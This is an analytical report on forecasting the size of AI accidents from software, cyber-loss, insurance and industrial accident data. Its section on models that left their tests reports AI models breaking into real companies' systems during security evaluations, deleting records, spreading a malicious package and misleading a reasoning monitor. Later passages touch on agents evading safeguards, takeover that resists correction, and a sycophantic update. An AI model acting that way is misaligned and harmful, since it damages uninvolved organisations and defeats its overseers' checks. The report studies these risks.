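| 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 274 years |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |

Engineers often use a beta between 0.01 and 0.1 for duplicate pumps and valves. Even a small beta makes a back-up much less useful. If two pumps each have a failure probability of 0.001, both fail one time in a million when their failures are independent, but about one time in 10,000 when beta is 0.1.

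Beta is close to 1 for identical programs that receive the same input at the same time, as CrowdStrike's did. It can be much lower if the copies receive different inputs. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw in MCAS, but the flaw was dangerous only when a sensor failed, and sensors on different aircraft failed at different times, so the fleet had two crashes, months apart, rather than hundreds in one day. A shared fault causes a very large accident only if something triggers it in many copies at once. The model is also too simple for large groups, because it assumes that a shared cause disables either all the units or none, when a real fault might disable a third of them.

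### Do independently written programs fail independently?

One possible defence is to have several teams write separate programs for the same task and use the output that most of the programs produce. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at two American universities, working independently with the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases.

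The programs were good, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same input, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently, and in some cases eight failed together. The programmers had made different mistakes, but these often caused failures on the same unusual inputs because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

Voting still helped in a follow-up, where groups of three versions failed about 19 times less often than a single version on average. An engineer who assumed the versions failed independently would have expected a larger improvement and might therefore have removed other safeguards. Companies that buy AI models from different suppliers could make the same mistake if the models learned from similar data.

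### When a whole fleet of cars stops

Self-driving cars in a fleet run the same software and can injure people, and their operators update the whole fleet at once. In May 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled the software in 1,212 cars after minor collisions with gates and chains. In December it recalled 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled 270 cars in May 2025 after a crash in Las Vegas, and 332 in December because some had crossed into the wrong lane.

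These recalls are software updates that don't require a workshop visit, so an operator can correct every car within days, whereas a nuclear company might need years to modify its reactors. But an update works only if the engineers have understood the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still passing its buses illegally after the company had changed the software.

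On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood in junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. The whole fleet relied on the same support staff, a weakness that testing one car at a time could not have revealed.

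Stopping a fleet can also cost more than the accidents that prompted it. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. That is over three times the Parametrix estimate for CrowdStrike. If all copies share a fault, the safe response is often to stop them all, so the cost grows with the size of the fleet even if very few have failed.

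### Fitted distributions of cyber losses

Researchers have fitted severity distributions to thousands of software-related losses, but attacks make up most of the data. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008. For events that exposed more than about 70,000 identities, they estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 (± 0.1).

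They also offered an explanation based on the size of organisations. The largest losses grew roughly as the organisation's number of employees to the power 1.3, and the number of organisations with at least S employees falls roughly as 1/S. The number that could lose at least V identities should therefore fall as V to the power −1/1.3, which gives an exponent of 0.77. The range of sizes among the potential victims is enough to produce a heavy tail, as it is with airliners.

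Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) found in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* that the tail later became heavier, with the exponent falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They also estimated a maximum breach size of about 200 million records. But hackers had stolen the details of nearly 3 billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, which the company had not disclosed when the paper appeared. The estimated maximum was therefore already too low by a factor of about 15, which is a good reason to distrust maximums that analysts infer from loss data alone.

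*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) separates hacks from accidental disclosures in 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records each. The tail exponent for hacks fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Accidental disclosures were less extreme and showed no clear trend. For recent hacks, a lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a ceiling fitted about equally well, and both fitted better than a Pareto without a ceiling.

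A count of records is a poor measure of harm, because the cost per record falls steeply in large breaches. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, Eling and Wirfs (2019) used financial losses instead. They studied 1,579 incidents that each cost more than $100,000, and found a median loss of $1.5 million and a mean of $43 million. The exponent of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang cite for cyber losses comes partly from this study. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) found a lighter tail in complaints to the French police, with an exponent of 1.24 for losses above about €10,000. They concluded that the mean is finite. However, a more standard fit to the same losses gave an exponent of about 1.02, so it is unclear whether the mean is finite.

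### Accidents without an attacker

There is much less data on accidental losses. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used two databases of financial losses and fitted separate tails to malicious events and to negligent ones, such as system errors and unintended disclosures.

| Database and cause | Losses in the fitted tail | Tail exponent | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
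| Advisen, malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |

Negligent events have a heavier tail than attacks in one database and a lighter tail in the other, and the ranges overlap in both. A loss 1,000 times larger is about 80 times rarer if the exponent is 0.64, and about 2,800 times rarer if it is 1.15. These data cannot establish whether accidents or attacks have the heavier tail, and a forecaster who uses the usual exponent of 0.6 to 0.7 for accidents is relying mostly on data from attacks.

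Accidents seem to be expensive when they happen. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, divided 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020 by cause. On average, errors in processing transactions cost $86 million, errors in configuring systems $19 million, and malicious data breaches $25 million. The two types of error made up only 2.5 percent of the events but about 10 percent of the total loss. The averages are very uncertain, since there were just 39 processing errors and their median cost was $2.6 million, far below the average.

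All these databases have a more serious weakness as a guide to common-mode failures, because they mainly record losses at individual organisations. CrowdStrike's update could appear in them as a $500 million loss at Delta and hundreds of smaller losses elsewhere, rather than as one accident that cost at least $5.4 billion. That total is more than the combined losses from all 96 processing and configuration errors in Malavasi and colleagues' data, which were about $4.4 billion over 13 years. An exponent fitted to losses at single companies therefore leaves out the chance that one failure will hit thousands of companies at once.

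### A closer guide to AI than reactors or dams?

In some respects, the software record is a better guide to AI accidents than the record of reactors and dams. AI models are software, companies run many copies of the same model, and an update can change all of them at once. Reactors and dams differ from site to site, so a design fault at one may not exist at the next. Like AI agents, Knight Capital's servers could spend the company's money faster than its staff could understand what was happening.

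The software record is a much weaker guide to deaths. Two crashes of one aircraft type account for nearly all the deaths in the Therac-25 and 737 MAX accidents, and these are too few events to estimate the tail of the distribution. The machine that the software controls limits the death toll, so the dam record would be a better guide to how many people a fault in an AI-operated dam could kill. The software record would be more useful for judging how many dams might fail together.

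An AI failure may also take longer to fix. CrowdStrike and Google identified the faulty file or policy within hours and withdrew it. Engineers often cannot find the part of an AI model that causes a particular behaviour, and switching back to an older version helps only if that version lacks the fault. Past outages may therefore be a reasonable guide to how fast an AI failure could spread, but a poor guide to how long it would last.

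## What do recorded AI accidents show so far?

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures that accepts reports from anyone and relies heavily on news stories. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. This includes bad chatbot advice and robot collisions, but also fraud that uses faked videos. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs a tracker based on these reports, classifies about half of the incidents as caused intentionally by people or AI systems, so at most about half are accidents. Deepfake video systems account for more incidents than any other kind of system.

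### Scoring incidents from 1 to 5

In the MIT tracker, a language model reads the reports of each incident and scores several kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5, where 4 or 5 means severe or catastrophic harm. The tracker's developers found that the model's scores match a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' scores match each other. This is reassuring only if experts usually agree, and a short news story often gives them little information.

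The OECD runs a separate monitor that uses AI to summarise and label news about AI incidents. Two of its entries from August 2026 appear to describe the same event, in which a Meta model entered another company's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes it as harm to property and disruption of operations. Anyone adding up the entries could count one accident twice, with two different severities.

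Even accurate scores from 1 to 5 would be of little use for fitting a tail. If the top score covers everything above 100 deaths, for example, accidents that kill 200 and 20,000 people get the same score. Some categories also have almost no data. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* had only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment.

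The number of recorded AI incidents depends on the collection. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study that matched 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026 with a list of 55 threats. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat. The study found no incidents of model drift, in which a model gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes, although insurers publicly claim that seven products cover it. Drift probably costs companies money, but a slow decline rarely makes the news. Lists of industrial accidents similarly undercount delayed deaths.

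These counts cannot give an accident rate without a measure of exposure. If reports double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may have used it, or journalists may have written about it twice as often.

### Are incidents becoming rarer per use?

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and separate disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and removed content. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. They gave company spending double weight because the other measures mostly reflect consumers.

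Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index rose 19-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent. Trout and his co-authors recalculated this ratio leaving out each series in turn and then each pair of series. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the database and the lawsuits, so it relied on company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

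The researchers suspect that the database misses a growing share of incidents, because chatbot mistakes become less newsworthy as they become routine. This would account for the whole decline only if the share of incidents that the index captures had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is a large drop, but not an absurd one for a new technology whose users often prefer to keep failures quiet. The usage figures may also overstate the growth in exposure, because newer models process much more text to answer the same question and Google's total includes AI answers that appear automatically in search results.

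A more serious problem is that much of the incident index doesn't measure accidents. Banned accounts and removed content mostly reflect misuse, and some represent harms that the companies prevented. Trout and colleagues argue that including prevented harms makes their finding conservative. But both indices start from 2023, so prevented harms would affect the trend only if their share of the index changed.

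The one comparison within a single company is much less encouraging than the combined index, which fell by an average of 56 percent a year. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. Better detection may explain some of the difference, since a company that looks harder for violations will find more of them.

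### Are the worst losses getting worse?

Trout and colleagues cite several public cases to support their view that the largest losses are rising. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search results. By 2026 a growing number of families were suing AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues expect that some of these cases could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

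A larger maximum loss does not necessarily mean a heavier tail, because a longer list of incidents will usually contain a larger one. With a Pareto tail, the typical largest loss grows with the number of incidents n as

largest loss ∝ n^(1/α)

With 3.8 times as many incidents, the largest loss would typically be 3.8 times as high if the tail exponent alpha were 1, and about nine times as high if alpha were 0.6. The jump from one refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger than either increase. However, these are selected examples, and several are claims that no court has decided. AI also caused serious harm before chatbots, as when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

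The better argument for rising severity is that companies are giving AI agents more authority, which lets them do more damage. This is a good reason to expect larger losses, but there are too few recorded cases to measure the change.

### When one model serves many companies

According to Trout and colleagues, an estimate of the enterprise market shows that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80 percent of deployments of the large models that AI agents run on. They also say that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on these three providers. If the estimate is about right, the largest provider must have at least 27 percent of deployments.

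Leung and colleagues call this concentration the one new problem in insuring AI. They argue that a failure in one widely used model would simultaneously cause losses for every insured company that relied on it. An insurer can pay for a few clients' losses from everyone's premiums only if most clients do not have losses at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for up to $10 million each, and 1 percent of them make a full claim in a normal year, so it pays $100 million a year. If one AI provider serves 27 percent of the companies and its model fails badly enough for all of them to claim in full, the insurer owes $2.7 billion, or 27 years of normal claims.

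That is close to a worst case. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers have a back-up from another provider. Back-ups help when a model stops working, but much less when it keeps working and gives wrong answers that nobody notices. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions, and withdrew it about a week later. A fault can also reach every customer but harm only a few, as with other common-mode failures triggered by a particular input.

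Insurers currently exclude large outages at model providers from their policies and cap AI cover at tens of millions of dollars. Leung and colleagues found no product on the public market that covers the combined losses of many companies from one failed model.

### Models that left their tests

In 2026 several AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target computer to find hidden information. Developers use the tests to learn how dangerous a model could be before release, so they run it without some of its usual safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four such break-ins in September.

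Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, which Claude attacked. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real computers ran it.

The measured harm was small. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies access to several hundred rows of one company's data as the most serious effect. According to the September assessment, the model also deleted some records there. The malicious package was online for about an hour before the site's security systems removed it. One of the 15 computers belonged to a security company, whose database Claude entered with stolen credentials. For comparison, CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled 8.5 million computers.

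*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026. It stopped once it had identified them as real, and it reportedly took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Meta's model reportedly altered another company's internal systems (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). OpenAI's model, by contrast, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

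The testing firm Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, and it attributes the Google and Meta incidents to the same problem as Anthropic's. Statistically, these cases are therefore closer to one failure than to several independent ones, even though the models came from competing companies.

These incidents could easily have stayed out of the public record. The first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google thought its case did not require public disclosure and confirmed it only after a newspaper report. Only 2 percent of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened before a system's release, and that share probably reflects what gets disclosed more than where accidents happen.

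Anthropic also changed its explanation within two months. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these incidents, but a reckless model could still cause a different accident elsewhere.

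### Can these near misses serve as precursors?

To analyze AI near misses the way nuclear analysts do, researchers need to know how much the systems were used during the period studied and how likely each near miss was to become a disaster. Both figures are hard to find.

The first has at least three candidates. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allows internet access in some tests, and its *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Cyber Daily reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and later about 481 million records of many kinds.

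| Runs with an incident | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (AISI) | 122 runs of one challenge | 1 in 12 |
| 6 (Anthropic, July) | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 (Anthropic, September) | 481 million records of tests, training and other activity | 1 in 69 million |

The last two rows describe nearly the same incidents, but their rates differ by a factor of about 2,900. The right denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was told to attack something and had a working internet connection, but neither rate uses it. AISI's rate has a better denominator, though it covers one unusual challenge and counts unsanctioned actions, which are not necessarily successful break-ins.

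The second number is the probability that a near miss would have become a large accident. Anthropic estimated part of it by restarting its models from points in the original runs. The model that had stopped after identifying its target as real usually continued the attack in these reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. In a simulated version of the software-package incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

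These experiments measure how often a model continues, but not how much damage would follow. The damage depends on whether the model reaches a small company's website or a hospital's records, and on how soon somebody stops it. Anthropic's seven runs would together count as 0.07 major accidents if each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing one, but only 0.0007 if the chance were 1 in 10,000. Nuclear analysts can take such probabilities from a detailed model of the plant, but no comparable model exists for everything an AI agent might reach on the internet.

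The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the software-package incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. For now, the testing incidents help find weak safeguards, much as nuclear precursors do, but they are not enough to estimate how often large AI accidents will happen.

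### What data would a severity distribution need?

Neither the MIT tracker nor the two insurance papers fit a severity distribution to AI accidents. Leung and colleagues explain that no insurer selling AI cover has published the claims data needed to do so. Two of the specialist insurers had been selling this cover for less than two years, and Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, does not publish its losses in that much detail.

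A useful dataset would give each accident's cost or death toll, include every known accident above a fixed threshold, and separate accidents from misuse. It would also group losses by cause, so that a faulty model that harmed 500 companies counts as one large accident, not 500 small claims. To estimate how often accidents happen, researchers would also need a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks agents perform with access to money or important systems.

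Estimating the exponent precisely would take a fairly large sample. If the exponent is near 1, about 100 accidents above the threshold would narrow its 95 percent range to 0.8 to 1.2. At 20 such accidents a year, collecting them would take five years, and by then nobody would be using the models involved in the earliest ones.

Insurance claims data would help, but they would understate the largest losses. For a policy with a $10 million limit, the data would show a $10 million payment whether the loss was $10 million or $1 billion. Failures at model providers would not appear at all if the policy excluded them. Researchers would need the full loss as well as the amount paid.

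Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. They cite a project that has collected malpractice claims against American anaesthetists since the 1980s. Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56 percent of those claims in the 1970s to 32 percent by the 1990s, a change in severity that a count of claims would not have shown. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents involving some AI systems, but much of that information will be available only to regulators.

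## Do AI accidents belong in the same class as industrial accidents?

Too few AI accidents have known costs to fit a severity distribution, so a forecaster who wants one has to borrow it from another field. Researchers often compare AI with nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft. Some think AI accidents have the same mechanism as industrial ones, while others only recommend that AI companies copy the way well-run industries manage danger. Borrowing the tail of an industrial distribution requires the stronger claim that the sizes of AI accidents follow a similar distribution, which the main papers on the subject do not make.

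### The argument for a shared mechanism

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. Operators often cannot see why a machine-learning system produces a given output, and the system may act faster than they can intervene. Its developers have goals besides safety, and competition pushes them to release it early. Maas concluded that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He also expected fewer warnings, because people may not recognise a near miss in a system they do not understand. But he made an exception for slower uses, such as a court consulting an algorithm before sentencing someone, because there is time to notice a mistake.

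Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, 2023) classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, like universities on Perrow's chart, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected future AI to be tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. AI agents have since moved a long way in that direction, now that companies let them take consequential actions with little oversight. The paper also adds two properties to Perrow's. AI is widely available, whereas few organisations can build a reactor, and it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. Both are reasons to expect more accidents, but neither determines how large they will be.

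They also cited Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had described. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that Perrow did not count it as a normal accident. AI could therefore have as many normal accidents as nuclear power and still have a very different severity distribution.

Of these papers, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) comes closest to measuring severity. In its scoring system, an analyst rates the coupling and complexity of each thing an AI system controls, and notes how quickly the system's output takes effect and how easily people could correct it. The analyst then estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the system. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that this is very hard to estimate. For software that controls a reactor's cooling,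 estimates could range from a lost day of production to the loss of the core to a meltdown that harms millions, depending on which safeguards the analyst assumes will work.

Their system also rates the energy involved, and puts computers in the same low category as household appliances. That makes sense for fires and explosions but not for financial losses. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost billions of dollars without releasing any dangerous energy.

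### The argument for shared lessons

A second group of papers makes claims only about management. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI systems should work together as high-reliability organisations, which study near misses and let anyone halt operations, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot meet that standard. At 15 public events, face recognition used by police in South Wales identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff at an event can check each alarm before anyone acts on it, but an officer with a body camera facing an armed suspect cannot.

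*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It argues that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand but failed to act on them, and that AI systems are "not so novel" as to need a new science of safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI, and uses it to argue for better safety records and clearer legal liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses an "AI Three Mile Island", but the comparison is about the damage one company's accident could do to the reputation of its whole industry.

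All this advice could be sound even if AI accidents had a completely different severity distribution. Hospitals adopted checklists from aviation, although a surgical mistake rarely kills more than one person. The lessons also don't always transfer easily. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and that some newer safety practices may undermine established risk management.

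### Four reasons to doubt the comparison

One problem with the comparison is that AI has no agreed unit of exposure like the reactor-year, which is useful because one reactor-year is much like another. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, it grows eightfold in a year. An accident rate per task would then count a one-hour job and an eight-hour job equally, though the longer one gives the agent many more chances to do damage.

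Copies of a model can also fail together. Leung and colleagues applied six traditional tests of insurability to the failure of a model that many companies share. This risk passed the tests of randomness and moral hazard, since clients cannot choose when the model fails or control its provider. It failed the test of independence because every client could have a loss at once, and the test of price because a premium that covered the largest combined loss would be more than any client would pay. They describe that largest loss as unbounded in the limit because the number of clients keeps growing, although it has a ceiling at any given time, which will probably be higher next year.

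A third difficulty is that AI systems change within months. The 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on an earlier system's safety record. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the new flight-control software had worked well in a military tanker, and that this was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the version in the MAX differed in important ways. Two generations of an AI agent may differ much more than those two versions did, and an agent differs even more from a reactor.

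Finally, an AI agent differs from industrial equipment such as a valve because it can choose what to do. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways in which a reactor or spacecraft might fail, but cannot do so for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. An agent may also look for ways around its safeguards. Suppose that three independent safeguards each have a 1 in 100 chance of letting a fault through. A fault that meets each safeguard once will pass all three one time in a million. An agent that can make 100 attempts at each, with the same chance every time, will pass all three about one time in four. An agent that looks for ways around safeguards adapts to them much as an attacker does, even if nobody intends any harm, so past accidents are a poor guide to what it will do.

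These objections apply to some AI systems more than others. Few apply to a program that sorts scans in one hospital and runs the same version for years.

### A normal technology, or one with a heavier tail?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think developers and the companies using AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives are too weak. Familiar methods can help, such as giving a system only the access it needs and adding automatic cut-offs. If they are right, the best reference class for an AI accident is usually the industry where it happens. But they also wrote the essay that rejects deadly accidents as a reference class for AI catastrophe, so they do not endorse every use of the industrial record.

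The opposite view is that the tails of industrial accident distributions are too thin to represent very capable AI systems. Kierans and colleagues compare a reactor meltdown with a misaligned AI taking control from people. A meltdown mostly damages one region, whereas a takeover could affect everyone, and the AI might resist correction, which a melted core cannot do. No list of industrial accidents contains anything similar, so a curve fitted to such a list could badly underestimate the chance of a takeover.

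*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models this concern mathematically. In the model, an AI system stays safe until some quantity, such as its computing power or autonomy, crosses a critical value, and then it jumps to a dangerous state. In the main example, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. Very large losses then require the quantity to go very far past that value, so the loss has a heavy tail only if the quantity has one. Perrier has no data to support the assumption that it does, so the model is best read as a description of what could happen.

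The tail for nuclear accidents is already extremely heavy, so "too thin" may also be the wrong complaint. With the nuclear exponent of 0.55 and no ceiling, about 1 in 4,800 accidents above $20 million would cost more than $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI has a separate mechanism for catastrophe, like the one proposed for dragon kings, and whether any ceiling would stop it.

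### Four questions, four systems

Whether AI accidents belong with industrial ones depends on the system and on what the forecaster wants to borrow. Four questions help:

- Do the accidents have similar causes?
- Can we count the exposure?
- Is there a known ceiling on the harm?
- Do people learn enough from one accident to prevent the next?

The questions about causes and ceilings matter most for borrowing a severity distribution. The other two matter more for estimating frequency.

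| System | Similar causes | Countable exposure | Known ceiling | Learning between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot | Partly | Yes, in conversations | Per patient, but not per fault | Slow |
| Trading agent | Yes | Yes, in orders or money traded | For one firm, but not for a market | Fairly good |
| Grid controller | Mostly | Yes, in hours of operation | Yes, if grids do not share software | Good |
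| Widely deployed agent | Partly | No agreed unit | No | Weak |

A medical chatbot that gives bad advice is more like a careless doctor or a faulty drug than a chemical plant. Suppose a million people receive the same wrong answer and it seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them. The 100 victims would be spread over so many hospitals that doctors might not notice a pattern. Kroll and colleagues describe a real case of hidden harm, where an American model used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Malpractice claims and drug safety records would be a better reference class for the chatbot than industrial disasters.

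Knight Capital's faulty software is a close precedent for the trading agent. A firm's capital and trading limits restrict what its agent can lose, and exchanges record every order, so investigators can reconstruct an accident. Operational losses at banks, with published exponents of 0.7 to 1.2, are a reasonable starting point. They would be a poor guide if many firms used the same model and its output led them all to sell at once.

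An AI grid controller fits the industrial class best. Engineers have studied blackouts for decades, and the size of the connected grid limits how many people can lose power. Much depends on whether the software acts alone. *The Missing Variable* (2025) gives the example of a control room where an AI alert directly triggers an operator's action. The operator provides little protection if the alerts are nearly always right and take time to check. Maas cites an extreme case from 2003, when Patriot air-defence crews trusted a faulty identification system and shot down aircraft from their own side.

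Of the systems considered here, a widely deployed agent fits the industrial class least well. Some of its accidents will resemble ordinary software failures, but it can also choose harmful actions, and it may gain access that its owner never intended to give it. There is no agreed way to measure its exposure, and its developer may replace the model before anyone has finished investigating an accident. The tail of the industrial severity distribution can serve as one scenario for such an agent, but I would not call it an estimate.

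### What happens if we borrow the tail anyway?

Suppose that AI accidents costing more than $20 million follow a Pareto distribution with no ceiling. If they happen at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one above a size x within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt(x/u)^(−α))

Here u is the $20 million threshold, so x/u is 50,000 for a trillion-dollar loss. With an exponent of 0.55, about 1 accident in 384 would be that large. The table gives the chance over ten years, using the exponent for nuclear costs (0.55), one often found for cyber losses (0.7) and one found for many other catastrophes (1).

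| Tail exponent (alpha) | 1 accident a year | 10 accidents a year | 1 in the first year, then doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.6% | 23% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Even the two steady rates lead to estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The last column, which assumes that accidents double each year, has 1,023 over the decade. Recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but most were far smaller than $20 million, and ten years of doubling is a strong assumption.

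Other assumptions widen the range further. The exponent of about 1.3 between the 20th- and 98th-largest property losses on Marsh's list would give a chance of 1 in 130,000 at one accident a year. If accident costs had a ceiling below a trillion dollars, every figure in the table would be zero. The chance also depends on whether cost includes lost economic output. Trout and colleagues warn that $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown. If we count such an accident as a trillion-dollar one, the chance at one accident a year rises from 2.6 to 8.8 percent for an exponent of 0.55, and from 0.02 to 0.2 percent for an exponent of 1.

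This range is too wide for an insurer to set a premium or for a government to decide whether a trillion-dollar accident is more likely than a severe pandemic. The calculation still supports two weaker conclusions. First, a decade without a trillion-dollar accident would be almost no evidence of safety, since even the 2.6 percent estimate implies a 97 percent chance that none occurs. Second, a forecaster who gives a single precise figure has chosen an exponent, a growth rate and a ceiling, and should state all three. At a steady rate, moving the exponent from 0.55 to 1 changes the estimate about 130-fold, while a tenfold change in the number of accidents changes it at most tenfold.

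### How risk modellers propose to estimate AI losses

Most recent proposals combine borrowed data with expert judgement. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that modellers can estimate how strongly AI losses cluster only by using similar events, such as cloud outages, failures in software supply chains and faulty model updates. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses each outside source for a narrow purpose. For example, it uses cyber claims to decide which costs to include and engineers' reports on software failures to identify what can go wrong. This is more defensible than transferring a source's whole distribution, because a source that is a good guide to repair costs can still be misleading about the most extreme losses.

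Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, would start from the losses of a similar system without AI and add a small chance of something much worse:

F_AI(x) = (1 − ε)·F(x) + ε·F_Z(x)

F is the borrowed "lookalike" distribution, such as that of delays caused by ordinary warehouse robots. F_Z is a generalized Pareto distribution for extreme failures, and ε is the probability that a failure is extreme. Experts choose ε and the shape of the tail, and analysts revise both as data arrive. The estimate of F_Z will improve much more slowly than the estimate of F, which should improve quickly. If ε is 1 in 1,000, it would take about 100,000 failures in total to collect 100 extreme ones, enough for a rough estimate of the tail exponent.

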